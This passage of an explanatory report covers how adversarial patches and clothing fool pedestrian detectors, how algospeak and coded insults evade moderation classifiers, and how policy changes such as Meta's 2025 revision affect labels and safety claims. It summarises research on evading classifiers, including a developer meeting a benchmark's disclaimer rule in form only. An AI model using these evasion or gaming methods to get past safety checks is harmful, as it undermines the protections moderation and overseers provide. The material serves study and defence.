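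The method is efficient only when costs have a fairly simple structure. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar result for the more modest goal of finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve. The cost of replacing a word depends on who will read the post, so it is unlikely to be simple.

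### Patterns that hide a person from a detector

Researchers have studied how a person could evade a pedestrian detector by carrying an adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimised to make a model fail. The patch lowers the detector's score for the person carrying it. Other patches make a detector report an object that isn't there.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed an adversarial pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed two actors turning around in them. The clothes defeated Faster R-CNN, an established detector, in 96% of images, and each of nine versions with added defences in more than 64%. An attack counted as a success if no detected box overlapped the person by more than half, so it could succeed even if the detector drew a box around the legs alone, which might still make a car brake.

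Patches work less well in conditions closer to driving. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches at distances of up to nine metres. Average precision for people rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew, and brighter light also weakened the patches. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about nine metres to stop, so it has to detect people from at least that far away, where these patches had lost much of their effect. Patterned clothes are larger, so they may work from further away.

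*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan and Hu, 2026) also describes existing attacks as effective in controlled settings but not robust to physical variation. However, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a simple test from a moving car in which a research detector missed a standing pedestrian wearing a printed patch.

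An attack that fools the detector may still not change how the car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied attacks on stop signs, the road target researchers have examined most. They measured how often five published attacks hid a real sign from a detector, then fed those rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software. The attacks succeeded against the detectors about 45% of the time on average, but the car never ran a stop sign. The detectors usually found the sign before the car had to brake, and the tracking software then kept it in memory.

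This is reassuring only about attacks whose designers ignored the rest of the car. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the whole system, the violation rate rose by around 70%.

Attacks on commercial systems have also had mixed results. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems and found a much lower success rate than expected. Attacks on some functions succeeded every time, but that success didn't generalise across commercial systems. These results may not apply to pedestrians, because pedestrians move and turn, and a car may have to detect them at short notice.

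There is little evidence that anyone uses such attacks maliciously. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) examined eight prominent cases of supposed real-world attacks on machine learning, none of them on roads. Several turned out to be academic demonstrations or weaknesses that researchers had reported to the company. The survey is three years old, and a crash caused by a patch might look like an ordinary detection failure. Still, it is hard to see a motive. A pedestrian who hides from cars risks their own life, and anyone who wants to stop a driverless car can stand in front of it. The more likely danger is that someone tampers with a sign or another person's clothing.

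Raff and colleagues also calculate when a more robust model is worth having. Suppose a share p of inputs are attacks, every attack fools the ordinary model, and the robust model handles attacks as well as other inputs. If the ordinary model's accuracy is A and all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only if its accuracy is lower by less than

z = A × p

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If one pedestrian in a million wore an adversarial shirt, it could miss only about one more pedestrian in a million before it did worse than the standard model. Robust models usually lose far more accuracy than that, so installing one only to stop these attacks could cause more deaths than it prevented. RAND recommends combining different kinds of sensor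 to protect military systems from adversarial attacks, and this would also help with ordinary failures, such as those caused by darkness.

These attacks don't change what "pedestrian" means. An annotator who sees a photograph of the actors in their patterned clothes will readily label them pedestrians, and they count as pedestrians under every labelling rulebook. The detector has made a mistake, which engineers can correct without rewriting a rule.

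### Disguised words and coded meanings

In moderation, some attacks exploit the model in the same way, but others exploit the definition.

| Attack | What an annotator would decide | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern on a shirt | Pedestrian | The detector or the sensors |
| A banned insult in odd spelling | Violation | The classifier |
| An innocent word that a group uses as an insult | Violation if the annotator knows the code, harmless if not | The annotators' knowledge, then the labels and the classifier |
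| A hostile remark kept just inside the written rule | Not a violation | The rule, if the platform wants to ban such remarks |

Odd spelling is the closest match to an adversarial patch, because people can still read the words. A coded insult is harder to deal with, because annotators who don't know the code will label it harmless and the classifier will learn from those labels. A remark that stays within the rule will remain up even if the annotators and the classifier apply the rule perfectly.

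A rule that relies on a visible marker makes verdicts consistent, but it is especially easy to satisfy in form only. For instance, a chatbot's developer could meet AILuminate's disclaimer rule for medical advice by adding a disclaimer to every answer, including the bad ones.

"Algospeak" is wording that people adopt to avoid automated moderation. *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper on hate speech research, distinguishes it from dog whistles, coded political messages meant to win over one group without provoking another. Algospeak only has to evade a machine, but a dog whistle must also go unnoticed by some of the people who hear it, possibly including annotators.

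Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tested how such disguises affect seven language models. They altered 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways at five strengths, producing 700 versions. The models judged whether each version was misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to recover the original words.

The disguises that hid a statement best were also the hardest to understand. With GPT-4o-mini, the main example, about 2.7 code words per statement made the model miss half the statements, but a single code word already reduced correct recovery to 40% of cases. By contrast, with one kind of altered spelling, the model could recover most of the words and still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the strongest setting.

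This trade-off supplies the cost in Hardt and colleagues' model, because an author loses every reader who can't follow a post. Fillies and colleagues point out that people who share references can understand more heavily disguised posts, so a close-knit group can evade a classifier while losing fewer readers than someone addressing the general public. The experiment can't measure the size of this difference, because it used language models in place of human readers.

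Close-knit groups that promote eating disorders online adapt to moderation rules. According to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026), platforms typically ban specific terms, and users respond by inventing new ones or switching to images and sounds that outsiders don't understand. Innocent material, such as an image, can also acquire a harmful meaning after a cultural event. Banning that image would then remove many posts by people who don't know its harmful meaning.

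### Harmless users who adapt

People also use algospeak when they have nothing harmful to hide. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) gives the example of TikTok users who write "leg booty community" for "LGBT community". Others replace words for sex or suicide so that they can discuss these subjects. An interview study that Fillies and colleagues cite collected 70 examples of algospeak from content creators. The number of harmless users who write this way is unknown, but they have good reason to, because classifiers have often flagged reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse.

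These users are in the same position as the people whose posts scored 4 and 5. By adapting, they also make the classifier look better than it is. If 100 people expect a wrongful removal and 80 of them reword their posts first, the platform records at most 20 wrongful removals instead of 100. The 80 who reworded have still lost the use of an ordinary word, and people searching for that word won't find their posts.

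A platform that treats disguised wording as a sign of guilt will hurt the same users again. They disguised their words because the classifier was unreliable, and the platform then counts the disguise as a reason to remove the post. They may respond with a new disguise, which gives the platform another term to investigate but no information about hate.

### Whether to publish the rules

Waymo can publish its labelling rules for pedestrians without worrying that anyone will exploit them, because nobody gains by carrying a ladder slightly longer than the rules' two-metre threshold. A platform that publishes equally detailed rules on hate tells hostile authors exactly where the boundary is.

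The main argument for publishing a rule is fairness. Many users discover a rule only when a platform enforces it against them. Without the text, they don't know how to avoid breaking it, and they can't argue in an appeal that their post complied. Outsiders also need the text to judge whether the rule is reasonable and whether the platform follows it. An article in Nieman Lab, a journalism site, commended Facebook for releasing its internal moderation rules. Schaffner and Bhagoji (2024) found that many platforms now publish their policies in some detail, though these vary widely.

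The argument for keeping rules secret is that people adapt to what they can see. Hardt and colleagues note that organisations often give gaming as a reason to keep classifiers secret, particularly in credit scoring. Gaming probably gets easier as the rules get more detailed. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), a think tank, observes that platforms divide broad ideas such as "influence operations" into many narrower policies, which are easier to administer, much as a criminal code divides theft into offences like burglary and robbery. But narrow policies also let a careful author look for something hostile that they don't cover. A broad ban on demeaning people is harder to evade but also harder to apply consistently.

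Pluralistic's *como is infosec* (2022), a commentary on content moderation, applies the computer-security principle that "there is no security in obscurity". A system that is safe only while attackers don't know how it works will fail when they find out. Hardt and colleagues also consider secrecy fragile, since information can leak and outsiders can learn a classifier's behaviour from its decisions, but they accept that some classifiers may perform well only if they stay secret.

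The principle fits moderation imperfectly. A manufacturer can publish the design of a good lock because each customer's key stays secret. A published rule on hate speech has no equivalent of the key, so an author can evade it completely by staying just inside it. However, a platform can rewrite a rule faster than a manufacturer can replace every lock.

Publishing the rule and publishing the classifier are also separate decisions. Users need the rule and its exceptions to know what they may write. They don't need the threshold, the list of watched spellings or unlimited test access to the model, which mainly help people attack it. A platform could publish the rule and its exceptions, withhold the other details from the public, and let independent auditors examine everything. HIIG's *Disclosure Rules for Algorithmic Content Moderation* (2020) calls for a "multi-level transparency regime", partly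 because automated moderation removes acceptable content and the public learns little about its accuracy.

This division works less well for weapons. A rule that listed exactly which steps a chatbot must not explain could help someone build a weapon, so developers have a stronger reason here to publish only the general categories and show the details to auditors.

These arguments would be easier to weigh if we knew how much evasion increases when a platform publishes its rules. Algospeak on TikTok suggests that withholding details doesn't prevent adaptation, because users guess the rules from which posts disappear, but it doesn't show whether they would evade more successfully with the details. A platform could test this by releasing detailed guidance for one category at a time and having reviewers examine random samples of posts before and after. Without such evidence, fairness seems a good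 enough reason to publish rules on ordinary speech, because a determined author can find much of the boundary by trial and error, while most users will never try.

### What a fixed test set can support

A fixed test measures how a classifier performs on inputs that people produced before it could affect them. If h(x) is the correct label for the original input, f is the classifier and Δ(x) is the input after its author has adapted, the two error rates are

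test error = Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)]

deployed error = Pr[f(Δ(x)) ≠ h(x)]

In the five-post example, the cutoff of 5 classifies all five posts correctly in a fixed test but only three once authors adapt. The cutoff of 3 classifies three correctly in the test and all five after authors adapt. A developer who relied on the test would choose the worse classifier, and a larger test set of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

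Zhang, Hu and colleagues provide a real example in their study of FNC, a defence that earlier researchers had tested against patches of a standard size. At that size, FNC kept a detector's average precision above 53%, compared with 37% for an undefended detector. Against patches 1.5 times as large, designed with the defence in mind, FNC made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues write that the earlier results may have given "a false sense of security". Zheng and colleagues also found that attacks designed around a defence can overcome most of its protection.

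A fixed test set for pedestrian detection keeps most of its value because hardly anyone dresses to defeat the detector. Its results can support a claim about ordinary people in the conditions it covers. Results from a fixed hate-speech test set support a much weaker claim, because they apply only to authors who haven't yet responded to the classifier. The hate-speech test is still useful for finding faults, since a classifier that misses undisguised insults will probably miss disguised ones too.

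The labels in a fixed test set can also hide attempts to get around the definition. If the annotators didn't recognise a coded expression, they will have labelled its hateful uses harmless. A classifier that later learns the expression is then charged with a false positive each time it correctly flags one of those uses, so it scores lower on these examples than a classifier that never learned it.

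A better safety argument has to account for people who are trying to get past the classifier and can change their approach after each failure. It would then make a claim about effort, such as that 20 skilled testers failed to find a reliable bypass in 500 hours. Even a very low success rate per attempt, such as the one serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer classifiers, doesn't predict the rate in use. Ordinary errors are spread over many inputs, but an attacker who finds a bypass can repeat it and share it with others, who may succeed on their first attempt.

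Raff and colleagues recommend that, after a classifier is released, people carefully label a random sample of its decisions to put an upper limit on the share that could be attacks. If reviewers find no evasion in 3,000 randomly chosen posts, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below one in 1,000. That limit covers only evasion the reviewers can recognise. To catch coded language, the platform needs reviewers who know the communities involved, and it has to keep sampling because a code none of them knows could appear the following week.

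## Keeping definitions up to date

A classifier can get worse even when nobody is trying to evade it. People start using new vehicles, symbols take on new meanings, and companies rewrite their policies. Each kind of change needs a different fix, and a team that confuses them may relabel correctly labeled data or keep labels that have become wrong.

### Three kinds of change

Let x be an input together with the context an annotator needs to judge it, such as its date and the conversation around it. Let v be the version of the labelling policy. If annotators all interpret the policy the same way, the correct label is

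y = g_v(x)

When electric scooters first appear in a city, the mix of inputs changes but g_v stays the same. A detector may do badly on the new inputs, but the old labels are still correct. Developers can estimate this kind of weakness by testing on data that differs from the training data. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 32 detectors on the validation and test sets of three driving datasets. The median gap was 1.6% for nuScenes, 3.8% for Waymo and 3.6% for KITTI. But the nuScenes team had chosen its test drives to match the others in weather, time of day and city, so the small gap doesn't show how a detector would perform on streets that have changed since the data was collected.

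A change of meaning is harder to notice because the input can look the same. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan spread a hoax that the "OK" hand gesture was a white-power sign. Some white supremacists then began using it sincerely, and in 2019 the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that tracks extremism, added it to its database of hate symbols. Most people who make the gesture still mean "OK". A photograph of it from 2010 keeps its harmless label because its context hasn't changed, but the same photograph posted today under an article about immigration is a different input and may need a different label.

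When a company changes the rule itself, v becomes v + 1, and the correct label changes for every x where

g_v(x) ≠ g_(v+1)(x)

A new version of the definition can change the label of any input, old or new, as soon as it takes effect. New inputs and new meanings can't change the label of a fixed input x, because the labeling function g_v gives x the same label as long as the version v stays the same. If a platform instead judged old posts by how people read them now, the reading date would be part of x, and labels would change gradually as usage shifted.

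A policy change can lower a classifier's measured accuracy even when the model and the posts stay the same. Suppose a two-class classifier labels 95% of posts correctly, and a new policy reverses the correct label for 20% of them, chosen independently of the classifier's errors. Its accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

Rules can also change without anyone deciding to change them. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a driving dataset, puts electric scooters in a class for portable personal vehicles and "scooters and mopeds" in the motorcycle class. If annotators start to read "scooters" in the motorcycle class as meaning rental electric scooters, they are applying a new rule under the old version number.

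### Electric scooters and delivery robots

Dataset makers have responded to electric scooters in several ways. Waymo counts the rider as a pedestrian, while Peng and colleagues use the label "rider". *Mixed Signals* restricts "pedestrian" to people on foot. Scale AI, the labelling company that annotated nuScenes, has a "pedestrian with object" label that covers people on scooters or skateboards, and a "wheeled pedestrian" label for people on skateboards, roller skates and scooters without motors. Someone on a skateboard therefore fits both labels.

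A delivery robot isn't a person, but it travels along the pavement and crosses roads, so a car might predict its path fairly well by treating it as a pedestrian. Waymo's core definition doesn't cover the robot, because nobody would recognise a knee-high box on wheels as a pedestrian. None of nuScenes' 23 classes was made for it either. A separate class would let a car predict that the robot will cross the road without giving it the same priority as a child.

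What happens to the old labels depends on how the rule changes:

| Change of rule | Example | Work on old data |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two classes | Score "personal mobility" as "pedestrian" | Code converts the labels |
| Split a class | Separate scooter riders from people on foot | Annotators recheck every pedestrian |
| Move a boundary | Leave the scooter out of the rider's box | Annotators redraw the riders' boxes |
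| Add a class | Label delivery robots | Annotators search every image |

Adding a class can take the most work because there may be no old label to look up. Merging classes takes little work, but only if the original annotators kept them separate. The nuScenes annotators labeled "personal mobility" separately, so the team could start scoring these road users by changing one line of the class mapping. *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset, lists 395 personal-mobility boxes and 208,240 adult pedestrians. A detector that missed all 395 would lose only about 0.2 percentage points of overall recall, so the team would have to report this group separately to learn anything from the change.

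Reusing old labels also carries old decisions forward. The nuScenes team later labelled 1.1 billion individual lidar points. According to Fong and colleagues, it kept the same classes, used the existing boxes to assign the first labels, and then corrected doubtful points by hand. This saved a lot of work, but if the original annotators had put someone in the wrong class, that person's points would have started in the wrong class too.

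### Meta's revision of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta replaced its hate speech policy with one on "hateful conduct" for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page shows the additions and deletions:

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Expressly allowed | Calling people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation; arguing that one sex should not hold military, police or teaching jobs |
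| Removed from the list of violations | Comparing women to household objects or property; calling transgender people "it"; denying that a protected group exists |
| Still banned | Slurs; comparing people to insects or microbes; Holocaust denial; general calls for segregation |

Meta also deleted a sentence from its rationale stating that hate speech creates intimidation and exclusion and may promote offline violence.

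A platform can delete a line from its policy and still ban the content that line described. The Independent pointed out that Meta had moved its example of comparing Black people to farm equipment to its list of harmful stereotypes, where it is still banned, although *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) lists such comparisons as now allowed. Similarly, Meta deleted "filth" from one list and added "dirtiness" to another. The Independent also reported that the public policy only summarises the detailed, usually secret rules that moderators apply. Outsiders comparing the two public versions can therefore only estimate which labels changed.

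Schneider reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would remove restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". FIRE, an American free-speech group, welcomed Meta's recognition that perceived bias can drive users to smaller platforms where everyone thinks alike, but wasn't sure Meta's plans would work.

GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy organisation, said the changes made Meta's platforms unsafe. Meta had argued for the changes on the principle that people should be able to post what they can say on television or in Congress. The digital-rights group EFF objected that Meta had applied this principle selectively, mainly by allowing more anti-LGBTQ speech. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) called the revision a tactic to earn favour.

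The Oversight Board responded in April 2025, complaining that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*. The Board also wanted Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy because rules should be neutral, according to PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025). The word is still in Meta's text. The Board also asked Meta to assess how the revision might harm immigrants, and Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* lists this request as "Assessing Feasibility".

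People can also disagree about how to label an example under a written version. In the Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* on immigration posts, a minority disagreed with the majority about what one German post implied about immigrants. If Board members with time to study a single post can't agree, annotators won't always agree either, so g_v is less definite than it looks in the formula.

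### Measuring across a change of policy

Critics' claims about the revision were partly predictions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin*, for example, estimated that enforcement "could be halted" in 97% of key areas. Such predictions are hard to test because the revision also changed what counts as a violation.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers how common violations are, how much content Meta acts on, how much of that it finds before users report it, and how much it later restores. If Meta acts on fewer posts, users may have become less hostile, the rule may have become narrower, or Meta may be searching less. Meta did reduce its use of automated detection, and the Oversight Board warned in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that this could have uneven effects, especially in countries in crisis.

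To separate a change in behaviour from a change in the rule, a platform could label random samples of posts from before and after the revision under both versions. The results might look like these invented figures for the share of violations:

| Sample | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| After the revision | 0.14% | 0.08% |

If the platform published only the figure for the rule in force, violations would seem to fall from 0.10% to 0.08%, even though they rose when either rule was applied consistently. The samples would have to be large, since measuring a rate of 0.10% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 posts.

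### How to maintain a versioned definition

Each version of the written rules needs a number, a start date, an owner and a reason for the change, and the team has to keep the old versions. Peng and colleagues' Annotation Negotiation Card has a field for this. They say current industrial practice suffers from "reactive updates", so many teams probably change a rule only after it has caused trouble.

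The team then tags every batch of labels with the version of the definitions that the annotators used. Without tags, the team can unknowingly combine batches that followed different rules and gave identical posts opposite labels. A model trained on both may learn a mixture that matches neither rule. The tag should include the software version too. The changelog in *nuscenes-devkit 1.2.0* records that the nuScenes tools stopped supporting the early "teaser" data when the full dataset came out in March 2019. Anyone who wanted to repeat a test on the teaser data would have needed the older tools.

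When a definition changes, the team has to find the labelled items it affects. How many items the team has to search depends on whether the change narrows or broadens the definition. Suppose a company has labelled a million posts, 10,000 of them as hateful. A new exemption can only affect those 10,000, but a new ban can affect any of the other 990,000.

For a large search, Lu and colleagues have moderators write keyword queries for the people or subjects in the new rule and use example posts to retrieve others with a similar meaning. The moderators then read the results and correct the labels. The search will miss some affected posts, so the team should also check a random sample of the posts it didn't return. If none of 300 sampled posts needs a new label, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rest do. With 40,000 unreturned posts, that could still leave nearly 400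 wrong labels.

Annotators relabel the affected items under the new version, preferably without seeing the old labels. Including some unaffected posts would show whether they are applying a new exemption too broadly. The team should store the new label beside the old one, because later tests need both.

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. After a policy change, the classifier should keep its verdicts on unaffected items and change them on affected ones, as in PolicyShiftBench. The team should score the two groups separately. Suppose a test has 800 unaffected posts and 200 affected ones, and the classifier gets 780 and 40 right. It has hardly learned the new rule, since it gets only 20% of the affected posts right, but its overall accuracy is still 82%.

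Finally, the team needs to be able to roll back the rules, labels, model and threshold together, since nobody has tested the old model with the new threshold. A platform also needs a record of every post it removed under the withdrawn version so that it can review those posts. In a car, the driving software must recognise the classes the detector reports. If a new detector reports "scooter rider" to older software that treats unfamiliar classes as "other", the car could predict that a moving person will stay still, which was one of the failures in Tempe.

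### Updating decided cases instead of the model

Lu and colleagues' CaseLaw system avoids retraining by keeping the policy in a library of decided cases. A language model reduces each post to its main claim, topic, style of expression and most suspicious phrases. A second model turns this summary into a list of numbers, and the system finds the 16 library cases with the most similar lists. Each case counts as a vote for its own label, but only if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a human reviewer if none of the cases reaches its threshold.

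After a policy change, moderators relabel the affected cases, which changes how those cases vote without changing either model. Restoring the old labels reverses the update. A reviewer can also see which cases produced a verdict.

The test used the Xiaohongshu posts about hostility between men and women. Experts simulated the policy change by writing exemptions for four kinds of content: non-hostile emotion such as missing a former partner, constructive views on relations between the sexes, legal or safety information unconnected to real events, and factual discussion of one person that doesn't generalise. The exemptions changed the correct labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts.

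Lu and colleagues report precision and recall averaged over the four risk levels instead of a single accuracy figure. Class-RAG, another system in the comparison, also uses an editable library, but it gives the retrieved examples to a language model, which makes the decision.

| System | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
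| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 78.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |

CaseLaw lost less than two percentage points on average, but its recall for high-risk posts fell from 90.1% to 83.8%. It therefore gave the wrong level to about 16% of the most serious posts after the change, up from about 10%. A platform would probably care more about this drop than about the average.

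The method saves training but not labelling. The library contains 40,000 cases, so about 8,000 needed new labels if the changes were spread evenly. A team could also use those same labels to retrain an ordinary classifier, which would be the fairest comparison. The results also don't show how many affected cases the search would miss in practice, because the benchmark records which posts changed.

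The simulated change was also an easy one, because exemptions only lower a post's risk level. A new ban would require moderators to search the safe cases, and a new category would start with few precedents. CaseLaw's average F1 was 64.0 with only 1,000 cases in the library, compared with 83.8 with the full library.

New posts for the library come from the platform's own moderation logs. Moderators check a sample of each batch and admit the batch if at least 95% of the sampled labels agree with their judgement. Up to one label in 20 could therefore be wrong, and the mislabelled posts would help determine how later posts are classified.

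### When an old safety argument stops holding

A company might claim in a safety argument that its detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians, citing a test in which the detector missed 100 out of 10,000. Suppose the company then redefines "pedestrian" to include people on scooters, and annotators find 50 of them in the test images. Even if the detector missed all 50, the miss rate would be 150 out of 10,050, or about 1.5%. The claim about pedestrians as a whole would still hold, but the company would have no evidence that its car can detect anyone on a scooter.

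A new definition can also undermine an assumption elsewhere in the argument. In Gauerhof and colleagues' requirements, a person counts as close to the crossing if they are within one metre of it, and the car has 50 metres to stop from 60 km/h. Steady braking over that distance takes about six seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 8 metres in that time, so the one-metre margin is already tight. Someone on a scooter at 20 km/h covers 33 metres. Adding scooter riders to the class would break this part of the argument even if the detector found every rider.

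In moderation, narrowing a definition can leave an argument valid but less meaningful. A platform that removes 95% of hateful posts under one version of its policy might still remove 95% under the next, even though the next allows posts that the first banned. An advertiser or regulator who sees the same percentage could assume that users have the same protection. The platform should state which policy version the figure refers to and publish what changed.

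A narrower definition also turns some correct removals into mistakes. Suppose a classifier catches 950 of 1,000 violating posts, and a new definition allows 300 of the 1,000. If the classifier catches 95% of those 300, as it does of the rest, 285 removals that were correct under the old definition become false positives. The platform then needs new evidence to argue that it rarely removes permitted speech, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

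After editing a rule, a team can compare the two versions, list the affected items, and recheck only the claims that depend on them. Repeating every test after every edit could discourage engineers from improving their rules. If a car brakes and predicts movement in the same way for two classes, merging their labels may need no new road test. Version tags make selective rechecking possible because they connect each test result to the rule behind it.

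### What monitoring can reveal

A car records physical events that don't depend on its class definitions. If it hits a delivery robot or brakes hard for one, the event is in its logs no matter how the software classified the robot. If the fleet also saves data on objects that the software can't classify or keeps reclassifying, developers would probably notice a new kind of road user quickly.

A lack of incidents is weak evidence that a definition is still adequate. If a fleet drives a million kilometres without hitting anyone on a scooter, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three collisions per million kilometres. But if scooters were nearby for only 1% of that distance, the upper limit is about three collisions per 10,000 kilometres of driving near them, which is too high to be reassuring. A car may also fail to detect someone who steps back from the road in time,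 and the logs will contain no sign of the mistake unless another sensor detected that person.

A moderation team can monitor a random sample of posts, appeals and disagreements between annotators. If annotators begin to disagree about a gesture they used to allow without comment, its meaning may be changing, and the team has reason to consult people who know the communities that use it.

Measuring violations of the current policy can't show whether the policy is right. Since Meta's revision, a post that calls gay people mentally ill is no longer a violation, so views of it don't count towards the published rate. Meta would have to survey users or study who leaves to find out whether such posts drive people away, and its enforcement report on hateful conduct includes neither.
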